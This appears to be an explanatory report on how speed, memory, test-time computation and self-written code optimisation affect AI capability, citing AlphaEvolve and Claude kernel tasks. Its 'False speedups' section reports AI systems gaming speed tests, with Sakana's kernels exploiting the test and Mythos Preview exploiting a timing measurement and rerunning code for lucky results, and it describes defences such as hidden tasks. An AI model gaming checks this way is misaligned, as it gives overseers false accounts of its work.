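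The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, found facts in 512,000 tokens almost without error. But on the cups task and two similar ones, they often did no better than simple guesses, such as choosing a cup at random. Across the study, scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Another group of tasks required models to learn a pattern from examples, such as the style of a particular chess player. Scores on these sometimes rose at first but fell again as the input grew, even though more examples should make the pattern easier to learn.

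Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tracking tasks with code. A working agent could write a short program to follow the cups, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do. They are better evidence of how well a model's context can substitute for memory, which matters because many real situations are too untidy for such a program. More reasoning helped little. In tests of several smaller models, raising the reasoning limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes improved scores, but raising it further did not.

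*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 6,438 questions, most of them at set lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Models' overall scores for lengths up to a million tokens were on average 24.3% lower than their scores for lengths up to 128,000, with losses ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7. Some of the loss reflects the size of a model's context window rather than how well the model used it, because the test removed the middle of any text that was too long for the model.

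A single model can also keep one ability and lose another as texts get longer. GPT-5.2 still scored 98 out of 100 at learning from examples when the longest texts were included, but its score for retrieving information fell from 88 to 47. Yen and colleagues found that retrieval held up better than learning from examples, but their retrieval tests were simpler, so the result depends heavily on the task. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports the same sensitivity at 128,000 tokens, where several leading models did quite well until the questions became harder.

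*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All of them did worse at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points, and most became more likely to invent answers about things the documents did not mention. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of invented answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three models made least use of evidence near the middle of the context, even in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

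Training on longer texts helps only up to a point. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), models usually did best after training with contexts of intermediate length. Their performance levelled off or began to fall once the training context was about 15 to 32 times as long as the test texts, a range the paper describes as an approximate rule.

### Learning that lasts

A model normally loses what it learned from its context once that context is gone. An AI system can keep this information by saving notes to external storage or by training the weights further.

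Many agents already keep notes by saving a summary or a list of lessons to a file. A later session searches the file and loads what seems relevant. This doesn't require changing the weights, and a person can read or correct the notes. But the model can use a note only by reading it back into its context, so the weaknesses seen in the long-context tests apply here too. Huang and colleagues include a task of this kind, in which a model must find individual facts in the record of a long series of conversations. Notes also suit facts better than skills, such as playing the violin, which are hard to learn from a book.

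Further training can store new material in a model's weights. A common method adds a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, and trains only those. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the capacity of these adapters by training them on random sequences of tokens. On one model with 1.5 billion weights, the adapter stored 2.00 bits per added weight, which is within the range for ordinary training, though its true capacity may be higher. At that rate, 500 million extra weights would hold Landauer's billion bits and take up one gigabyte at two bytes each.

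Storage space is therefore not the main obstacle to lasting learning. One difficulty is speed. When some smaller models had to memorise too many sequences at once, their adapters learned the general statistics of the data but had not memorised a single sequence after 16,000 training steps. A person, by contrast, can remember a surprising event after seeing it once. Memorising random tokens is also much easier than learning a new skill and combining it with old ones.

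The other difficulty is forgetting. *Memory capacity of neural network models* describes a tradeoff between plasticity and stability that affects any network of adjustable connections. If the connections change easily, the network learns quickly but new memories soon overwrite old ones, whereas slower changes preserve old memories but leave new ones faint. An adapter leaves the original weights untouched, so its owner can remove it and get the old model back. While it is in place, it can still change how the model performs on unrelated tasks.

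### The memory wall

Reading weights and contexts would limit speed less if memory had improved as fast as processors. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *AI and Memory Wall* that every two years, over a 20-year period, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. In total, arithmetic became about 60,000 times faster, memory 100 times and connections 30 times.

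Engineers call this problem the memory wall, a name William Wulf and Sally McKee introduced in 1995. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in a small, fast store on the chip and fetches the other 20% from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five clock ticks, fetching takes more than one tick per item on average. A processor that can handle one item per tick will then spend time waiting for data, and faster arithmetic will not help.

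Slow memory access especially limits language models, because they do little arithmetic with each weight they read. Gholami and colleagues ran GPT-2, which writes one token at a time, and BERT-Base, a model of similar size that processes a whole text at once. The two needed about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to read far more data from memory.

AI chips now use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. HBM has greatly increased bandwidth, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review from August 2026, concludes that memory still limits these chips more than arithmetic does. The newest generation, HBM4, doubles the width of the connection to 2,048 bits, but demand for bandwidth is also growing because reasoning models generate many more tokens per question. The review also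 covers designs that do some of the arithmetic inside the memory, and others that let several processors share one pool of it.

### The memory-chip shortage

Memory has also become scarce. In late 2025, *Global Memory Shortage Crisis*, by the market research firm IDC, described an unprecedented shortage. Demand from AI data centres had outgrown the supply of DRAM, the chips used for main memory, and the three largest manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, were moving production towards more profitable memory for data centres. DQIndia's reprint of the analysis, *Global memory shortage crisis*, calls this a "zero-sum game" because a silicon wafer used to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for an Nvidia processor can't be used to make memory for a phone or laptop.

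By December 2026, IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders were taking about half of the available capacity for both DRAM and NAND, the flash memory used for storage (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects about 180 million phones priced below $200 to ship in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. It also expects new memory capacity to go to AI and servers first, with relief only in the second half of 2028.

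These forecasts have been getting worse. In February, IDC (2026) expected phone shipments to grow by 1.9% in 2027, but in December it expected them to fall by 12.6%. Samsung told investors in July that the shortage would be more severe in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). The company is moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts.

An AI developer with such a contract can still get more memory, while one without it may have to wait or pay much more. The shortage also makes memory-saving software more valuable. Without compression, the million-token context in the earlier example takes up as much memory as ten 16-gigabyte laptops have.

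## Whether more speed and memory make a mind more intelligent

A mind with more speed or memory can do more work in a day, but it may still be unable to do new kinds of work. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He used the example to distinguish a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is like a human one but faster, from a "strongly superhuman" mind, which is better in some way that faster hardware alone would not provide. He found it hard to say what that improvement would be.

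He still thought weak superhumanity could be dangerous. Suppose someone is locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner has years to plan an escape, and each of those years is only 32 seconds for the captors.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. More serial speed leads towards the speed form and more parallel capacity towards the collective form, but it is less clear that either leads to the quality form.

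*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of speed, an emulation that runs 10,000 times as fast as a brain and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to four and a half years of thinking, which is about what a thesis takes, and the result need not be better than a human's thesis.

The benefit of a larger working memory depends on how the mind uses it. If a mind compares every pair of items it holds, five items (about the human limit) need 10 comparisons and fifty need 1,225. If it considers every possible group, five items give 32 groups and fifty give about 10^15. Such a mind would therefore need far more computing power to use a larger working memory. The cups-and-balls tests of language models also showed that more memory alone does not produce understanding.

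### What a faster mind gains from the same world

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked what exactly speeds up. He considered a community of emulations living in a simulated world. If their computer becomes twice as fast, the emulations and their surroundings both run at double speed, and nobody inside notices. They have the same thoughts and make the same discoveries after the same amount of experienced time. They can detect the change only if they can see the outside world, which seems to slow down.

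If a mind's surroundings speed up but the mind does not, it gets more information for each decision. Hutter compares this to having slow colleagues who suddenly start answering quickly. The mind's decisions improve as long as it has enough computing power to use the extra information.

If a mind speeds up but its environment does not, it can think more about each observation but gets no more observations. Hutter expects such a mind to become more reflective and make better decisions, but suspects there is a limit to what thought can do with limited information. Bayes' rule gives one such limit exactly. Evidence multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of its probability under one to its probability under the other. If those probabilities are equal, the odds stay the same, however long the mind thinks. By thinking more, the mind can still discover that the theories' predictions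 differ, or come up with a new observation that would distinguish them.

Extra computing power could instead go into running more minds. Each mind is then as limited as before, though a larger society may invent more per year. Hutter allows that the society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But he sees no clear link between the quality of a decision and the number of individuals who take part in it.

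Some tasks also have a best strategy that no amount of speed can beat. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe never loses, so a faster player can only make the same moves sooner. Searching every line of play to the end of the game would give perfect play at chess too, but it would take far too much computation. Faster machines can therefore keep improving at chess, but only towards a fixed limit.

Hutter also shows how a choice of scale can make steady progress look like an explosion. Suppose a chess program's strength, I, rises steadily over a year from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. If strength is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, the same progress produces a score of 2 after six months and 100 after 361 days, and the score approaches infinity at the end of the year.

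The same question arises for intelligence in general. Hutter and a colleague had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They scored it between 0 and 1, giving simpler environments more weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but real systems could come closer to it.

Hutter gives two reasons why speed may still matter a great deal. First, many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which return better answers if they have more time. Some eventually find the best answer to a well-defined search or planning problem, but on more realistic problems that involve learning, they usually level off below it. Second, the real world is far richer than chess and may have room for minds much more intelligent than people. Hutter doubts that people are near the top of the scale of intelligence,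 but can't rule it out. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues more confidently that the limits of prediction still leave AI room to improve substantially on human intelligence.

Speed is clearly not the whole of intelligence, however. As Hutter points out, people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

### Letting a model think for longer

Developers can roughly test Vinge's question by giving the same language model more time to reason. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple method in which software blocks the marker that would end the model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait" to encourage it to reconsider. Accuracy rose clearly with longer reasoning, but the trend continued only "to some extent" when the software made the model continue two, four or six times.

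*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) applies the same method to two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and describes significant limits to it. To address them, it keeps only a changing selection of earlier thoughts in the KV cache.

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which a single long chain of reasoning eventually did worse than several separate attempts on the same budget. In another study they cite, raising the reasoning effort of AI agents gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark.

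One reason is that a model may change a right answer to a wrong one when it reconsiders. Yang and colleagues write the change in accuracy as (1 − p)r − pd, where p is the share of answers that were initially right, r is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and d is the share of right answers that it changes to wrong ones. Suppose a model corrects 20% of its wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If it starts at 50% accuracy, it gains 7.5 percentage points. If it starts at 80%, the corrections and new errors cancel out.

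### Making many attempts

A developer can also have a model try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. If p is zero, as it presumably is for a dog attempting algebra, extra attempts don't help.

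Most sets of problems include some that an AI model rarely solves. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that under a standard statistical model of how difficulty varies across problems, the share still unsolved after n attempts falls roughly as n^(−α), where α is small when many of the problems are very hard for the AI. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or 4 times as many for α = 0.5 and 16 times for α = 0.25. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also reports that once a model has solved the easy problems, each further one often takes exponentially more computation.

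A correct attempt is also useful only if someone can pick it out. When the answers can't be checked, a common method is to take the most frequent one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. Over thousands of attempts, the right answer will appear hundreds of times, but the wrong one will almost certainly appear more often. Taking the most frequent answer is then less reliable than making a single attempt, which would be right 20% of the time.

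Bay and Yearick measured this effect in existing records of small, older models. One model with a billion weights made 256 attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The model got 88% of the problems right at least once, but voting, which chooses the most common answer, was right for only 45%, and it had almost reached that level by 64 attempts. On easier school problems, a model with 8 billion weights improved from 77% with one attempt to 87% by voting, although its 10,000 attempts included a right answer to virtually every problem.

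*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found a similar gap on 441 hard geometry problems. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the share for which the system selected a right answer barely changed, from 37.9% to 38.0%.

### Why checking matters

Extra attempts help much more when a model can check them. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that reliably choosing the right one requires a further signal, such as the result of running a program or checking a proof.

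Yang and colleagues tested this with five inexpensive models and 100 programming problems, which makes 500 cases in all. With one attempt each, the models solved 419. The team then had every model write three programs per problem and compared several ways of choosing between them:

| How the final program was chosen | Cases solved out of 500 |
|---|---|
| The model's own choice of three | 376 |
| The model's own choice, or the first program if it failed to choose | 437 |
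| The program that passed the most example tests | 453 |

At least one of the three programs was right in 457 cases, so the tests found nearly all the available successes. Much of the models' poor result came from failing to name a choice. Even with that problem fixed, they did worse than the tests. In the 98 cases with both right and wrong programs, the tests led to a right one 94 times, compared with 78 for the models.

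The mathematics problems came without tests. Having a model choose from three answers raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.7. Majority voting on the same answers did almost as well.

No method produced an average gain for agents working in apps or at a command line. When one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, stopped to review its work every two steps, its successes on app tasks fell from 78 to 55 out of 160. Agents can't simply discard a bad attempt, because their actions have already changed files or accounts. But the other agent results are weak evidence about whether extra thought helps, because two of the five models often failed to complete the required planning steps.

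A stronger model with a single attempt usually beat a weaker one with extra time. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems, while the best inexpensive model solved 52. On the app tasks, Opus solved 148 and the best of the others solved 82. The exception was programming, where Flash solved 99 of 100 problems in one attempt. Yang and colleagues allowed at most four times the normal budget, so the experiment can't show what a thousandfold increase would do.

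A recent mathematical result gives some idea of what a very large computing budget can achieve. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to company figures quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the model's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. A single copy writing 54 tokens a second would have needed 76 years. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, so the effort resembled Bostrom's collective form more than a single fast mind. Quantity was only part of the explanation, because OpenAI also reported a "step change" in the model's performance. The work began after OpenAI heard a rumour that others had solved two problems of this kind.

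Binder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) recounts that Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with internal Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at one line a second would take a person 197 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers confirmed the proof in about a day with several independent checking programs.

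Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). But tests differ greatly in how long they take. A faster computer can check a proof sooner, while many scientific tests depend on events outside the computer.

### A fast mind in a slow world

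Suppose a mind thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person and needs the result of an experiment that takes a week, such as growing a culture of bacteria. It waits 7,000 days of its own time, or about 19 years.

Suppose a human scientist spends three weeks thinking for each week of experiment, so that each round of research takes four weeks. The fast mind does the same thinking in half an hour, but its round still takes just over a week. Its research therefore goes a little less than four times as fast, because the experiment limits the gain as sequential work does under Amdahl's law. Fifty such rounds, each depending on the one before, take almost a year of clock time and about 960 years of the mind's own time.

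The mind can use some of the wait to analyse old results and plan a more informative experiment. It could also run several experiments at once, if it has the equipment. Suppose each experiment takes a week and has two possible results, which determine what to try next. Ten rounds in sequence require ten experiments and ten weeks. The mind could finish in one week by simultaneously running every experiment it might need, but that would require 1,023 experiments. Each further round roughly doubles the number.

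Simulations can replace some experiments. Vinge notes that people already solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection by trying out possibilities in their heads. A fast mind could do the same with detailed computer models. This works well for bridges, because engineers understand the physics, but a simulation can't reliably predict a drug's side effects if nobody knows the biology that causes them.

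A long wait could also make a mind repetitive. Vinge thought that after a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would reach that point in a few years of clock time. It would live through about 80 years every month, so it would need room for a lifetime of new memories each month.

The effect of a slow world depends on the task:

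| Task | What the mind waits for | Benefit of thinking 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Computer checks | Very large, if the checks are fast too |
| Writing software | Programs and tests | Large only if these also run faster |
| Analysing existing data | Nothing, until the data have no more to reveal | Large at first, then small |
| Testing a drug | Changes in patients' bodies | Faster planning and analysis, but the trial takes as long as before |
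| Negotiating with people | Their replies | Better preparation, but little time saved |
| Avoiding a car crash | Brakes and steering | Much more time to choose what to do |

AI experiments run on computers but can still take a long time, so a faster mind may still have to wait for results. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human, a person who takes five seconds to reply would seem to take 83 minutes. Bostrom suggests that a fast mind could partly avoid such delays by having a tiny body or living in a virtual world, but neither would speed up an experiment that depends on bacteria growing.

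The slowness of the world helps the fast mind in an emergency. In the half second before a car crash, the mind has the equivalent of more than eight minutes to think, although the brakes work no faster.

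## How an AI system can make itself faster by rewriting software

Better software can get more thinking out of the same chips. Some changes run the same model more efficiently, while others replace it with a model that needs less computation and gives similar answers. Both kinds of change consist largely of writing and testing code, which language models now do well, so an AI system can help speed up itself or its successor.

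### Ways to use the same chips better

The most direct way for an AI system to make itself faster is to improve its kernels, the programs that run a chip's basic operations. The most important of these operations is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. Suppose each table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. A naive kernel fetches two numbers from memory for every multiplication, about 137 billion in all. A better one loads square blocks of the tables, called tiles, into the chip's own memory. With tiles of 128 by 128, it uses each number 128 times before discarding it, which cuts the number of fetches to about 1.1 billion. Larger tiles save more fetches until they no longer fit on the chip.

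Engineers can also store a model's weights less precisely. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight, but it takes up a quarter of the space and the chip can read it in a quarter of the time. The rounding changes the model's answers slightly, and too much of it makes the model worse.

A sparse model, such as a mixture of experts, needs less arithmetic per token, but all its weights must still fit in memory. Distillation instead trains a small model to imitate a large one. At each point in a text, the large model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the small model learns to match those probabilities. This teaches it more than training only on the token that actually came next.

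Finally, software that matches jobs to machines more carefully leaves less of a data centre's equipment unused. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half its processors are idle.

Better kernels and scheduling leave the model's answers unchanged, apart from tiny rounding differences. Sparse and distilled versions are different models, so they need to be trained and tested again.

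### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a system that improves programs by trial and selection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an automatic test that gives each version one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an earlier program from a database as a starting point, plus a few others for inspiration.
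2. It gives these to a language model, with their scores and any background notes, and the model proposes edits.
3. It applies the edits and runs the new program through tests of increasing difficulty, dropping programs that do badly on the early ones.
4. It adds the promising programs to the database with their scores.

The database keeps varied programs as well as the top scorers, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that leads to a better one. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many proposals and a stronger one to produce occasional, better proposals. It needed thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor FunSearch had used millions, so it could spend around 100 hours of computing on testing each one.

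Novikov and colleagues also tested how much the parts of AlphaEvolve mattered. On two mathematical problems, results were worse when the model had to start from the original program every time instead of building on its earlier successes. On one of those problems, results were also worse when the system used only a small language model. A better Gemini should therefore make AlphaEvolve better at improving the software that trains and runs Gemini.

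AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic test, so it can't work on a problem if someone has to carry out each experiment by hand.

### What AlphaEvolve achieved at Google

One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved decides which machine in Google's data centres should run each job. AlphaEvolve's rule gives each machine a score of −(c + m + m/c + c/m), where c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use and m is the share of its free memory. A higher score is better. The last two terms penalise a mismatch between c and m.

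Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, while one with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8. The second machine scores lower despite having more room because the job would use half its free processors but only a tenth of its free memory, making the remaining memory harder to use. After Google adopted the rule, it recovered a measured average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, equivalent to 7,000 extra machines for every million. Google preferred the rule to a trained neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

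AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. Google's engineers gave it half of a set of real matrix sizes and kept the other half for the final test. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule. The work took days instead of months.

Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, because the kernel accounts for a small part of it. If the kernel takes a share s of the training time, making it 1.23 times as fast saves s × (1 − 1/1.23), or 0.187s. A 1% saving means s is about 5%. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%. Making every part of the training 23% faster would have cut the total time by 19%.

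In another project, AlphaEvolve made an attention kernel 32% faster and sped up the processing before and after it by 15%. The kernel's settings matched those of a model in large-scale use, so adopting the faster version would speed up the model's answers rather than its training.

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU. Novikov and colleagues note that Google's other design software independently found the same simplification.

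Google has since used the system more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, describes the system as a regular tool for TPU design. In two days, the system found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of data), work that had taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and engineers used its ideas to reduce the storage needed for software by nearly 9%.

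Some customers reported larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger made some of its models about four times as fast. Google's engineers had already tuned much of the company's own software, which may explain the smaller gains there. Google chose to publicise these successes, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails to find anything useful. Google Cloud made the system generally available in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's (2025) announcement.

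### How well current models speed up code

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code for training a small language model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of 3 times in May 2025, according to company figures in BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gives these results for later models:

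| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model, average speedup | 17 times | 34 times | 52 times |
| Kernel task, best speedup | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times |

Mythos Preview beat the best human results on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, which made the tasks much less useful for comparing later models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, report a similar problem in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They conclude that the abilities useful for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

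A speedup of 399 times depends as much on the original code as on the model. Simple, untuned code may leave most of a chip idle, whereas AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup was over code that experts had already spent years improving. The kernel results are also noisy, since Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5.

Public competitions give AI systems a harder starting point. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents as of April 2026. At least one human contribution, a training method called Muon, has spread to much larger models, including Kimi K2. METR warns that an agent may already have seen useful ideas for the contest in its training data.

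Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on a related contest to improve the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. None matched the human record. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the record, Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%. Fable 5 made about half of its progress in the first 24 hours of its 8.7-day run. The ranking is only approximate because the runs differed in length and in the tools the models used.

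Agents can also be compared with people by cost, and in July METR (2026) proposed a measure of how much an improvement costs when either makes it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the cost includes labour, the AI model and computing for experiments. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% speedup in the NanoGPT contest. If that price stayed constant, doubling the speed would cost about $175,000. In METR's earlier tests, agents often did better than people on small budgets but fell behind as budgets grew and tasks got harder.

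Newer models have improved further. METR (2026) also uses the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the contest. Claude Mythos 5.2's strong results on it were a main reason METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

### False speedups

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to turn ordinary AI code into kernels for Nvidia chips. The system kept a record of its faster kernels and combined ideas from them (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*). Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times.

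A Twitter user then examined some of the kernels, and it turned out that part of the improvement came from cheating the test. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found several ways to exploit the test. The company apologised, closed many of the loopholes and promised to revise its paper.

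Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how such exploits work. In one, the generated kernel does nothing. The test reads the output from memory that still holds the correct answer from an earlier calculation, so it records a correct result produced in almost no time. In another, the model writes a new kernel but never runs it and calls existing software instead.

Stronger models still do this. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos Preview exploited the way the small-model training test measured time. The model also ran identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky measurement. If timings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of 160 runs of the same code will typically look about 5% faster than average.

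GSO, a benchmark based on real software, counts an attempt as successful only if the program still works and achieves at least 95% of an expert's speedup. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* found that up to 30% of a model's attempts gamed the test in ways that ordinary correctness checks missed. The benchmark now includes a separate check for such gaming.

One defence is to score the final program on tasks that the agent never saw, as Google did with the matrix-multiplication kernel. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* also uses hidden tasks, to measure how often an agent's score improves but its code does not. Google took further precautions with AlphaEvolve. The new tile sizes could not change the result of a multiplication, and experts confirmed that the attention kernel was correct for every possible input. Checking takes time, but without it a self-improving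 system could adopt a change that made it worse.

### How far a routine can improve

Every routine has a minimum running time on a given chip. Suppose a kernel adds two lists of a billion numbers each, using two bytes per number. It must read 4 gigabytes and write 2 gigabytes. An H100 can move about 3.3 terabytes a second, so the job takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, and any faster result must come from an error or cheating. If the current kernel takes 2.4 milliseconds, no rewrite can make it more than about 1.3 times as fast.

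A better algorithm can lower the minimum by removing some of the work. For example, if a program computes sums and then doubles them, one kernel can do both steps without writing the sums to memory and reading them back. FlashAttention, a widely used way to compute attention, applies the same idea on a larger scale. A text of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion pairs of tokens, and storing a two-byte score for each pair would take 20 gigabytes for one set of keys in one layer. FlashAttention works through the text in tiles and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table of scores.

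Matrix multiplication has improved in a similar way. Multiplying two 4-by-4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications with the method taught in school. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that needs 48. The saving grows when a program splits a large table into smaller ones and applies the method repeatedly. For 4,096-by-4,096 tables, the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's and less than a fifth as many as the school method. Extra additions and data movement can cancel much of that gain. The faster Gemini kernel did not use this method and still did the same arithmetic as before.

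Nobody knows the smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply two matrices together, even when they are only 3 by 3, so it is hard to say how much more such methods could improve.

### Yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure the combined effect of better training methods by how much less computation they need to match the old methods. If the old methods use computation C and the new ones get the same performance with C/f, the gain is f. Anthropic, in an explanation that Willison quotes, calls this gain a compute multiplier. With a multiplier of 4, a company can train an equally good model with 25 units of computation instead of 100, or use all 100 to train a better one.

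A gain in training efficiency doesn't make a model think faster by the same factor. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training text. If a fourfold saving halves both, the reduction in weights makes the model's top speed about 1.4 times as high, by Erdil's square-root rule.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews several estimates of past gains. The yearly rates below follow from the totals.

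| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 22,000 times | 2.5 times |
| The same, with a correction suggested by Whitfill | 2012–2023 | about 2,200 times | 2 times |
| Image recognition, Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | 44 times | 1.7 times |
| Language models at small scale, Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | under 100 times | under 1.5 times |

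To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so the total gain was a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. This is evidence against the claim, in the explanation Willison quotes, that compute multipliers simply "stack".

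The team then compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher level, so its advantage grew with scale.

This can happen if a model's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) under the old method and C^(−b) under the new one, where C is the amount of computation and b is larger than a. The gain f grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a is three-quarters of b, using 10,000 times as much computation makes the gain ten times as large.

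Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360 times at the scale of 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together supplied 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more at large scale. The computation used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so using a few discoveries on ever larger machines may explain much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries.

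The evidence for this is indirect, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights and the results for large models are extrapolations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that gains are the same at every scale, but acknowledges that they might depend on scale. If they do, a developer with a small, fixed amount of computing would gain less from new methods than one with a large amount. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that companies may keep their best methods secret, in which case estimates from published work miss some of the progress.

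*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents the case for scale dependence as conclusive. It describes an extreme version in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training computation to exploit them. An AI system that invented much better algorithms would then have to wait for more chips to get their full benefit.

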